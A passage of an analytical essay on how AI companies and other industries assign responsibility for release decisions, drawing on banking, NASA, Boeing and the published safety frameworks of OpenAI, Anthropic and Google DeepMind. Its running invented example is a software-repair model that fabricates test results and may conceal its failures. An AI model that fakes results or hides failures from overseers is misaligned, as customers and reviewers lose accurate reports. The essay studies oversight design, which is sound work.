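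An AI company could reasonably copy that division, but it may reorganise its teams several times a year, so a six-month-old statement of duties could name someone who has left.

### Signing for accounts, shuttles and medicines

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that the report is accurate to their knowledge and that they have evaluated the company's controls. They can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false report.

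Evidence on making executives certify company accounts is mixed. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their latest accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) found no sign that investors valued this, while Hirtle (2006) found that shares in 42 bank holding companies rose when their leaders certified. Outsiders find banks' accounts particularly hard to judge, which might explain the difference. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounting figures less but more often changed business decisions to improve their reported results, for example by cutting research spending. The Act changed many things besides certification, but an AI company that made someone sign for a single test score might see a similar shift, with the score improving and the problem moving elsewhere.

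In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the health company HealthSouth, of false certification, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty in connection with the fraud. Proving what an executive knew is difficult, and many executives now ask their subordinates to sign certificates too. This may prompt the subordinates to check their figures, or it may just give the executive a document to cite in their defence. Britain's reasonable-steps test handles the difficulty of proving knowledge better, because a regulator can ask why an executive didn't know.

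Signed certificates also failed to prevent the Challenger disaster. NASA's contractors and managers certified in writing that their parts of a flight were ready. On the night before the launch, Allan McDonald, the booster maker's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to go ahead, so a vice-president in Utah signed it instead. The officials who made the final decision did not learn of the refusal. A company that relies on signatures therefore needs a rule that whoever makes the final decision receives any refusal along with the certificate.

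NASA followed that principle in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the loss of Columbia. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recorded that they opposed the launch because foam might still come off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. They did not try to block the flight, since the crew could have sheltered on the space station. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly accepted the risk. Discovery flew safely that July, and although one safe flight can't prove that he was right, everyone knew who had decided and what the objection was.

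In the EU, a manufacturer cannot release a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person certifies that it meets the law and the terms of the medicine's authorisation. This person normally needs a relevant university degree and at least two years' practical experience. She can rely on tests that colleagues carry out, but she can't delegate the certification. Authorities can suspend her if they open proceedings against her for neglecting her duties, so she has a personal reason not to sign carelessly, even though the manufacturer pays her.

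Because every batch needs a certificate, there is no comparison group to show how many defective batches Qualified Persons stop. They can also miss a danger that the specification leaves out. In 2018 European authorities recalled blood-pressure medicines containing valsartan because of an impurity that probably causes cancer. The impurity had apparently been present since a Chinese manufacturer changed its process in 2012, but Qualified Persons kept certifying batches because the routine tests did not cover it. The software-repair model would pass in the same way if its release criteria covered only the average score.

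Batch certification suits a product made repeatedly to a settled specification. But each frontier model is new, and the hardest findings are those that no written criterion covers. It is probably better to follow NASA's 2006 practice for releases and to use British-style written duties for everything between them.

### A one-page record

Lawyers may object to any such record because a court or regulator could read it. They may advise people to write less, and objectors may soften their wording. To counter this, the company can let objectors write their own entries and promise that nobody will edit them. Staff may also protect themselves by writing a long file that nobody reads, which a one-page limit helps prevent. Routing the record through lawyers to keep it confidential would probably make people more candid, but it could also keep the record from the staff who need to learn from it.

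This sample covers the invented release, with three weeks to go.

| Field | Sample entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | On 13 April: launch version 3.1 on 4 May, if the test below succeeds; overnight use stays off | Someone applying the approval to a changed model or a wider launch |
| Decider | Head of product, named on 2 March before testing began; he can delay the launch | Shared approval that nobody owns; blame for someone who had no choice |
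| Evidence | The decider read all 11 transcripts on 10 April; the automatic checks caught none | A finding that shrinks to "some reliability issues" |
| Unknowns | Whether the model is concealing its failures; how it behaves on jobs longer than those tested | A summary that leaves out the doubt |
| If doubt remains | No launch unless 300 new runs of the repaired model contain no fabricated result | A burden of proof that shifts as the date approaches |
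| Objection | Head of safety, in her own words: "300 runs are too few for jobs this varied. I would wait a month." | Dissent that disappears once the company has a single position |
| Reply | The decider accepts the risk for supervised use only | Advice that gets no answer |
| Actions | Head of engineering finishes the repair by 27 April; the safety team runs the new test by 1 May | A promised repair that nobody carries out |
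| Stopping | The on-call safety lead can withdraw the model after any fabricated result at a customer | Staff coming to treat fabrication as normal |
| Review | On 4 August, a board member who took no part compares this page with what happened | Judging the decider by luck or hindsight |

The figure of 300 was chosen because a repaired model that still faked 1 percent of its results would have only about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent runs without faking any (0.99³⁰⁰). A test with no faked results would therefore be good evidence that the rate had fallen from 5.5 percent before the repair to below 1 percent, though only for jobs like those in the test.

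The board member should keep her view of the launch to herself until the review, so that the decider can't write the page to please her. The head of safety signs only her objection. If she also had to approve the release, she would have a reason to defend it when the next odd transcript arrived.

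## Should safety staff report to the people whose work they check?

In the sample record, the head of safety objects to the launch in her own words. How frank she is may depend on who sets her pay, and how much she knows depends on how closely her staff work with the engineers. A company can decide separately where its safety staff work and whom they answer to, though people often treat these as one choice between embedded and independent staff.

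### The case for each arrangement

The best reason to embed safety staff is that they can raise problems while they are still easy to fix. Suppose the software-repair model fakes results because its post-training rewarded it whenever the automatic tests passed, even when it had repaired nothing. A researcher on the post-training team could point this out in the week the engineers designed the reward, when changing it might take an afternoon. Three weeks before launch, the same change would require retraining the model and repeating every test. By then the engineers have spent months on the model and the head of product has promised a date, so they have reasons to resist the change that are unrelated to the evidence.

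Harvard Business Review's *Managing Risks* (2012) describes how JP Morgan Private Bank embedded its risk managers with the people who managed clients' portfolios in 2007, because a single deal can greatly change how much risk an investment bank carries. Gregoriy Zhikarev, one of the risk managers, explained that a portfolio manager might propose three trades that all added to the same kind of risk. Nine times out of ten, he said, the manager didn't want that, and they redesigned the trades together.

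The case for independence starts with the tenth manager, who did want the risk. Someone then has to refuse him, and a risk manager whose pay depends on him has a reason not to. The article warns that embedded staff can "go native" and start making deals instead of questioning them. Even a safety researcher who is willing to object will find it harder to believe that a reward taught the model to cheat if they helped design it.

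Independence also makes a researcher's approval better evidence about the model, because she could have refused without hurting her career. If refusing would lose her a promotion, the chief executive can learn very little about the model from her approval.

Suppose, with invented figures, that embedded staff learn of 90 percent of serious problems but press only half of those, while independent staff learn of half and press 90 percent of those. Either group would then press 45 percent of all serious problems. Staff who learned of 90 percent and pressed 80 percent of those would press 72 percent of the total, so it is worth looking for a way to combine the two arrangements.

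### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors published a widely used version of this model in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line is the people who take risks, such as traders and their managers, who are expected to control those risks as part of their ordinary work. The second line oversees them by setting limits, giving advice and challenging their decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

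In the invented company, the post-training and product teams would be the first line and should test and repair their own model. A safety function in the second line would decide which tests are compulsory, run some itself and challenge the release. An auditor might check what the company did about each serious finding from the past year, and wouldn't need to read the 11 transcripts.

Many AI safety researchers don't fit neatly into this scheme because they both build safeguards and judge them. A researcher who designs a monitor to detect fabricated results is doing first-line work. If she also certifies that the monitor is good enough for release, she is checking her own work. The simplest solution is for a colleague who had no part in the design to certify it.

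The model also leaves open whom the second line should report to. The 2020 version requires internal audit to be independent of management, but lets companies combine or separate first- and second-line roles. Having three lines on an organization chart also guarantees little. The parliamentary commission behind Britain's Senior Managers Regime found that the lines had blurred in the banks, and that staff who brought in revenue had more status than those who checked them.

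### Evidence from banks

The clearest evidence for giving independent staff the power to refuse comes from mortgage lending. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studied 76,372 applications to a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers had incentives to lend more, while risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans failed. Officers could approve safer-looking loans themselves, but a risk manager made the final decision if the borrower's rating was poor or the loan was large relative to the home's value.

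Loans just past the threshold for review defaulted less often than those below it, although they should have been riskier. In the bank's third and fourth rating classes before May 2009, officers could approve a loan alone if it was no larger than the value of the home, and 5.26 percent of these loans defaulted. Loans above that value needed a risk manager's approval, and 1.77 percent of them defaulted. In May 2009 the bank extended the reviews to more loans, and defaults dropped sharply among those loans but not among the rest. Berg estimated that involving risk managers cut defaults overall by more than half.

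The risk managers still approved about 80 percent of what they reviewed. If refusals alone had halved the default rate, the refused fifth would have had to default at three times the average rate (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1). That is possible, but loan officers may also have submitted better applications because they knew someone would check them. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who knows no more than anyone else about a proposed saint but has different incentives. The Church rarely rejects a candidate, because the advocate's presence is enough to make people behave properly.

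These risk managers were independent, but each dealt with the same branches every time, saw all the documents and usually decided within a day or two. They also judged thousands of similar loans, and the bank knew the results within two years. Safety staff who judge a few very different models a year get far less feedback.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whom the head of the risk department should answer to, which the mortgage study doesn't test. It compares 85 US banks. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors at seven of them and to the chief executive at six. The rest had neither arrangement. From July 2007 to December 2008, shareholders' returns were about 24 percentage points higher at the seven than at the other banks, and about 28 points lower at the six, after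 adjustment for size, capital and other differences.

Those are large differences, but they depend on 13 banks. If one of the seven had done 70 points worse, that group's average would have fallen by 10 points. Cautious banks may also have been more likely to have the risk officer report to the board, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledged they could not fully rule out such explanations. They measured how well shareholders did in a crisis, not safety, and they expected that reporting to the board might reduce a bank's profit in normal years.

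Other arrangements helped less. Giving the risk officer a seat among the bank's top executives made no significant difference to returns. In the study's estimates, a board risk committee was associated with worse returns unless it met at least seven times a year (the break-even point was 0.307 ÷ 0.048 ≈ 6.4 meetings).

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, followed 72 large US bank companies from the mid-1990s to 2010. They built an index of each bank's risk function from six facts:

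- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of risk was a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5 percent of days in a year, which was 4.7 percent for a typical bank. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with a fall 5 to 13 percent smaller, or roughly 4.1 to 4.4 percent. The link held when they compared each bank with itself over time, so a permanently cautious culture can't explain it. But a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. They thought this happened too, although further tests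 suggested it was not the whole explanation.

The study is better evidence that rank, pay and an attentive board matter than that risk functions should be independent. It is often cited for independence, but none of the six facts covers who reports to whom. For an AI company, it suggests comparing the head of safety's pay with the head of product's.

The strongest evidence against relying on the post itself comes from a study of US banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied,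 and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one method gave weak evidence that appointing an officer increased it.

Risk did fall across the industry after the law, perhaps because of the law's other rules. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also couldn't tell whether each officer reported to both bosses or had any power. Banks may have filled the post to satisfy regulators and carried on as before. Having a risk officer might even have led some banks to take more risk, since Pernell, Jung and Dobbin had earlier found that banks which hired a chief risk officer went on to use more derivatives. An AI company that appoints a head of safety could also take more risk if its engineers start to see safety as that person's job.

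### Influence that the chart doesn't show

Two risk departments with the same formal position can have very different effects. In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) studied the risk groups at two British banks, which they called Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had equal influence in theory, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's was barely visible outside its own specialism.

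Saxon's risk managers kept looking for important issues where their expertise could help, and developed tools such as a quarterly risk report. They controlled the design of these tools but included what business managers knew, and made sure that everyone could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers did only some of this well. *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014) draws on five years of research at two UK banks. It likewise emphasises making and adapting tools, alongside formal structure and personal connections.

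Two banks are too few to show how common this is, and a risk group may produce better reports because leaders already listen to it. Still, the idea is easy to try. The safety team could publish one page for every model version, showing how often the model fabricates results and on which kinds of job. Product managers would help choose the jobs, because they know what customers do, but the safety team would decide what counts as fabrication. If product managers use the page to plan their own work, they will see a rise in fabrication from 4 to 11 before anyone has to escalate it.

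### NASA's technical authority

The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that shuttle managers were responsible for cost and schedule and also controlled technical requirements and exceptions to them. Safety staff got much of their funding from the same programme. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the requirements, have sole power to grant exceptions, decide which events counted as abnormal, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

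Such an authority could have changed how NASA handled foam, because managers who wanted to keep flying would have needed an exception from people who gained nothing from the flight.

In NASA's first version, the chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to selected specialists called warrant holders. This gave them independence, but such a small group could hardly follow every part of the shuttle as closely as the engineers working on it. From 2006 NASA moved the authority into its field centres, where directors delegated it to senior engineers on each project. Rules issued in 2007 set up separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health.

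Under the later design, an engineer works alongside the project, but the project doesn't control the funding for her role as technical authority. If she and the project manager disagree, they can appeal level by level up to NASA's administrator. The manager may go ahead in the meantime but must inform the next level up. She has better access to information than the warrant holders had, but somewhat less independence, because a centre director also wants the centre to keep its projects. The administrator can still overrule objections, as he did in 2006 when he approved a launch that his chief engineer and chief safety officer opposed.

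The shuttle's later record is weak evidence about whether the reform worked. The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew. But NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three even without the reform ((111/113)²² ≈ 0.68). NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, and these changes probably did more to protect the crews directly.

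### Boeing's engineers

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's engineers had reported mainly to the business leaders of each aircraft programme, who were responsible for cost and schedule. In September 2019 the company decided that all its engineers would report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. It also set up a permanent safety committee of the board and a safety organisation under the chief engineer.

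Boeing employs and pays some of the people who check aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing later changed how it managed these employees too.

An expert panel convened by the FAA reviewed the company's safety culture in February 2024. It found that the new management structure had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities to interfere with these employees or retaliate against them. Managers could still affect their salaries and layoff rankings. The panel also found that there was a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and that some employees weren't sure how to report a concern.

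In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, according to the regulator, a Boeing employee had pressed one of these checkers to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, although the checker had found that it did not meet the standards. The new structure had not stopped a colleague from putting pressure on a checker whose judgement was sound.

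In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had removed it to make a repair and had not put back four bolts. The accident is a poor test of Boeing's 2019 decision, because that decision changed whom the engineers reported to and did little for production staff under pressure to finish aircraft. An AI company could make a similar mistake by giving its model evaluators an independent reporting line while the people who handle security alerts still report to whoever wants the training run to continue.

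### Protections like those of an independent agency

Moving a reporting line changes which manager can punish someone. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed limiting that power, using bodies such as the US Federal Reserve as a model. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. It also pays its own costs from interest on the securities it holds.

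Caputo applied this to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the team that tested models for it. As the rules then stood, the company's leaders appointed the group, its membership changed every year, and nothing protected members from removal. The board could overrule management, but it relied on this group to learn about problems. The chief executive therefore controlled who informed the people meant to supervise him. Caputo suggested that the board ratify appointments, that members be protected from removal, and that the company set aside funding for their work that did not depend on its growth.

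Boeing's experience supports protecting checkers from pay cuts and targeted layoffs as well as from dismissal, because a manager who can't dismiss a checker may still punish her in those ways. Someone outside management should also decide whether a stated cause is genuine, since a company can usually find a rule that an unpopular employee has broken.

But protection can reduce a researcher's influence. Suppose she values stopping a bad release at 10, and an objection has a 20 percent chance of stopping it, so objecting is worth 2 to her. If objecting also carries a 50 percent chance of career damage, which she counts as a loss of 5, the expected loss is 2.5 and she keeps quiet. Protection that cuts the chance of damage to 10 percent lowers the expected loss to 0.5, so she objects. But if leaders now see her as an outsider and her chance of persuading them falls to 4 percent, objecting is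 worth only 0.4 and she keeps quiet again. These numbers are invented, but Anglo's risk managers faced this risk.

A company also can't fully copy an agency. Congress wrote the Federal Reserve's protections, so a president can't repeal them alone, whereas a company's board can usually rewrite its own rules and may itself be replaced. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of them were leaving. Caputo accepted that internal institutions might not be enough and that outside regulation would still be necessary. He also acknowledged that protected safety teams would slow decisions and use resources, and that US courts have grown more hostile to independent agencies for similar reasons.

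A term of about three years would let members learn from several releases without keeping them long after their technical knowledge was out of date. Fourteen-year terms would be too long in a field that changes this quickly. As with audit chiefs, someone outside management should have a say in each member's next job.

### Working together, answering separately

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs uncrewed space missions for NASA, gave the people who check its work power over money. After it lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, it hired the engineer Gentry Lee to change how it managed risk. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, report that he thought the main problem was overconfidence among very able engineers who had rarely failed. Lee doubted that he would have received the authority or resources without the 1999 losses.

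A review board of independent experts questions each project's engineers and decides how much time and money the project must hold in reserve. According to Harvard Business Review, an extension of an earlier design might need an extra 10 to 20 percent of its budget, and an entirely new component 50 to 75 percent. The laboratory has postponed or cancelled projects that couldn't set aside these reserves.

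An AI company could do the same with testing time. If it planned four weeks of tests for a model that would work unsupervised overnight for the first time, a 50 percent reserve would add two more weeks. Dealing with the 11 fabricated results would then use time already in the plan, and the researcher wouldn't have to ask anyone to break a promise. This is the slack Galbraith described, except that the product team can't decide to give it up.

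The laboratory's board meets only once or twice a year because the risks of a space mission change slowly, while JP Morgan Private Bank needed daily contact because its risks could change with one trade. A frontier AI company has reason to embed safety staff during training, when engineers alter a model every week, and to seek independent review of major releases, which are rare and hard to reverse.

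The bank's embedded risk managers reported both to the business and to a central risk function. An AI company that copies this dual reporting needs to specify what each manager controls. The invented company might divide control this way for a safety researcher on the post-training team.

| Matter | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Where she works and which meetings she joins | Head of post-training | She hears about a new reward in the week engineers design it |
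| Which tests are compulsory | Head of safety | The team can't save time by dropping one |
| Pay, promotion and layoffs | Head of safety | The team can't punish an objection |
| Testing time held in reserve | A review panel from outside the product team | A late finding doesn't automatically threaten the launch |
| Who certifies a safeguard she helped build | Head of safety, who picks someone else | She doesn't check her own work |
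| Where a serious objection goes | To the person deciding the release and a board member, on the same day | No manager can shorten or delay it |
| Removing the head of safety | The board, for a stated cause | The chief executive can't replace her to get a different answer |

Most concerns should not need the separate route to the board member. At the Indian technology company Infosys, risk staff who work with local business teams handle ordinary cases and send only exceptions to a central group. Similarly, the researcher and the engineers would fix most problems between themselves, and she would write to the board member only if the engineers refused to fix something serious.

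Putting safety and research staff in one organisation, as OpenAI did in 2026, gives them daily contact, but the company must still decide who controls pay, compulsory tests and objections.

An embedded researcher may grow close to her colleagues whoever she reports to, so the head of safety should also move her to another model's team every couple of years.

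## Who decides on a model's release under AI companies' own rules?

In the invented company, a serious objection goes on the same day to both a board member and the person who decides on the release. At a real AI company, the safety framework is supposed to specify who makes that decision. It also determines which findings the company has to consider before a release, and it may not cover some dangerous ones.

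### OpenAI's route from test to decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every covered model before release and send a report of the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several functions. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, or AI that improves AI. If the results are unclear, it can ask for deeper work, such as having human experts attack the model.

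OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards reduce that risk enough. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. When a model crosses either threshold, staff write a second report, which covers the safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend changes. It also commits to keeping its requests as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

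The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". This at least makes one person responsible by default, although outsiders may not know when he has delegated the decision.

The group's advice may depend on one person's judgement, because its chair, whom OpenAI's leaders appoint, makes any final decision the group needs. If five of eight members thought the safeguards were too weak but the chair sided with the other three, the chief executive could receive a recommendation to release with no sign that most of the group disagreed. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but the framework does not provide for recording dissent.

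The 11 fabricated results might not enter this process. The framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and faked software repairs don't obviously belong in any of its three areas. They would matter if the model already had High capability in one of those areas, because OpenAI must then show that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to deceive people. A strong software agent may well be High in cybersecurity. But OpenAI could release a weaker model that behaves the same way to customers without the group having to consider that behavior.

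OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its 2025 framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It still used the existing thresholds in September, when *Path to Astra* rated the Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's November blog post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), added that a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before external release. The post says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every covered release, but the post doesn't replace the framework.

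### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop a release the chief executive has approved. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI made it an independent committee with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee that year.

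The committee's powers became part of an agreement with California in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee within the nonprofit. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. Delaware's attorney general set the same condition (Delaware News, 2025).

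On safety and security matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information it gets. OpenAI must tell California before any material change to the committee's authority.

These powers are much stronger than those in the Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring. Under the framework, the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary. The framework does not include the committee's power to stop a release that meets every threshold.

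The committee could therefore halt the software-repair model over 11 faked results, even if the Safety Advisory Group had no reason to consider them. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter told the Associated Press his remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including effects on users' mental health. But much of what the committee knows comes from briefings by company leaders. If the formal process screens out a finding, the committee may never hear about it, even if it has the power to act on it.

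The memorandum also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. A release that needs the committee's approval waits until the members decide, whereas a committee that can only halt releases has to act in time to stop one, so models go out by default when it is busy or badly informed. A separate contract sets out how the approval right works, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI has not published the relevant wording. Nor has the company publicly explained what counts as a safety and security decision.

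### Part-time members and no known staff

Not For Private Gain mainly criticizes the committee for consisting only of part-time board members. The coalition found no public evidence that any of the nonprofit's staff are dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit has hired people for grant-making and general operations. The campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* repeats the criticism.

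If five directors each gave the committee two days a month, their combined time would equal about half that of one full-time employee. They would have to cover every major release, internal tests, security incidents and the company's monitoring, so they would have little time to read transcripts themselves. They would probably depend on summaries from the people whose decisions they are reviewing.

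OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the staffing criticism publicly. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the company did not respond to a broader question from the news organisation CalMatters, which asked for details of how it would protect the foundation's independence. OpenAI could point out that its 2024 announcement promised the committee regular contact with safety and security teams. The committee has also used its power to delay releases, so its members evidently learn enough to object sometimes.

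The nonprofit is entitled to more help. Under the agreement with California, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about how much that is, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore already demand, for example, six full-time researchers for the committee.

OpenAI's nonprofit might not help the people who check the company, because most of the directors who would decide how much help to give also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 directors on the nonprofit's board, of whom only Kolter and, since September 2026, Paul Christiano don't also serve on the company's. The directors who serve on both have a duty to put the mission first in each role, but they still have to divide their time between the two.

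In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would study the company's models and safeguards from inside. Their findings could give the committee a second source of information. These organisations would not replace staff who work for the committee, choose questions on its behalf and stay from one release to the next.

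### Two frameworks at one company

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The two frameworks overlap but cover different dangers and make different commitments.

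| Matter | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own safety rules | Compliance with Californian law and the EU Code of Practice |
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Main dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
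| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model crosses a threshold and whether safeguards are enough | Its recommendations inform the written case for accepting a risk |
| Most dangerous models | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release while the risk is unacceptable, but no rule to stop development |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant new agents, among others | Covers some, for the risk that they evade oversight |

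Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. The coalition's best evidence is that the newer framework lacks a rule on stopping development and gives the Safety Advisory Group a smaller role. But the newer framework also covers much smaller disasters and adds the risks of manipulation and loss of control. The coalition contrasts the newer framework's statement that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts with a firmer promise in the Preparedness Framework. But even under that promise, OpenAI uses outside testers only when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.

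OpenAI named the newer framework as the one required by California's law, which allows fines when a company breaks its own published framework. A promise found only in the older Preparedness Framework may therefore be harder to enforce. However, the newer framework refers to the older one's appendix on decision-making, so lawyers could dispute how much of that appendix is binding.

The newer framework mostly assigns responsibility to legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees serious risks for EU purposes. A regulator can use this to identify which company to fine, but an employee with 11 troubling transcripts still has to consult the older document to find out which person can delay the launch.

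### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic makes one senior person responsible for running its safety framework. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post Jared Kaplan holds. Under that version, staff compiled a report on what a model could do. The officer and the chief executive then decided together whether the model's safeguards were good enough and whether to release it.

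If they decided to go ahead, they first had to send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision, the report and any internal or outside feedback. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its board. Sending the internal feedback is close to recording dissent, but the feedback could be a list of small corrections, and the rule did not require anyone to identify who had opposed the release.

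The third version of Anthropic's policy, introduced in 2026, relies on regular risk reports that set out the dangers of the company's models and its reasons for continuing. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the reports let Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. The board and the Trust must approve a report if the decision to proceed depends partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what competitors' models have already created.

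It is sensible to require more approval when a company justifies a release by how little risk it adds to that from competitors' models, because small additions can accumulate. Suppose competitors' models have already raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 3 percent, and a new model would add 0.2 points. If companies make ten such releases, each for the same reason, the chance rises to 5 percent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to relax safeguards after a competitor's release, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. The framework doesn't specifically require the board to approve the change.

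Under changes Anthropic made in April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. The Trust's right to outside advice is clearer than that of OpenAI's committee, which has a clearer power to stop a release.

These rules change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, ten weeks after version 3.2. Revisions can correct mistakes, but they can also change who needs to see a finding, so a researcher who looked this up in spring should check again before sending one.

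### Google DeepMind and four other companies

Google DeepMind assigns approval to councils. Under the framework it published in 2025, staff test for early signs that a model is nearing a dangerous capability. If the model gets close enough, they prepare a plan and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. A corporate governance body then has to approve the plan. The February 2025 version gave three examples: the AGI Safety Council that Shane Legg leads, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

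The framework listed the three councils with "and/or", so it did not specify which one would handle a particular model. It also left out how the members decide and whether Google's chief executive can overrule them. Outsiders could not tell from these rules whether one council could approve a model that another had refused.

The other four companies published shorter accounts of their decisions in 2025:

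- **Amazon:** The testing team reports any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and a company lawyer. Senior leaders approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch.
- **Microsoft:** The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results with a recommendation and make the final decision.
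- **Meta:** Research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other fields as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more information or requires more safeguards.
- **xAI:** The company planned to name a "risk owner" for each main danger, but did not identify who would decide on a release.

Under Amazon's rule, the chief security officer gets the result at the same time as the developers' boss, so the boss can't quietly hold it back. But the rule applies only above the threshold, and people with a launch date in mind may have influenced where the threshold was set or how hard the team tested.

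### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter divides responsibility in a way that resembles the three lines of defence used by banks. A board committee or another independent body oversees serious risks. Executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, who must not also run that work, supports and monitors them. Somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the whole system works.

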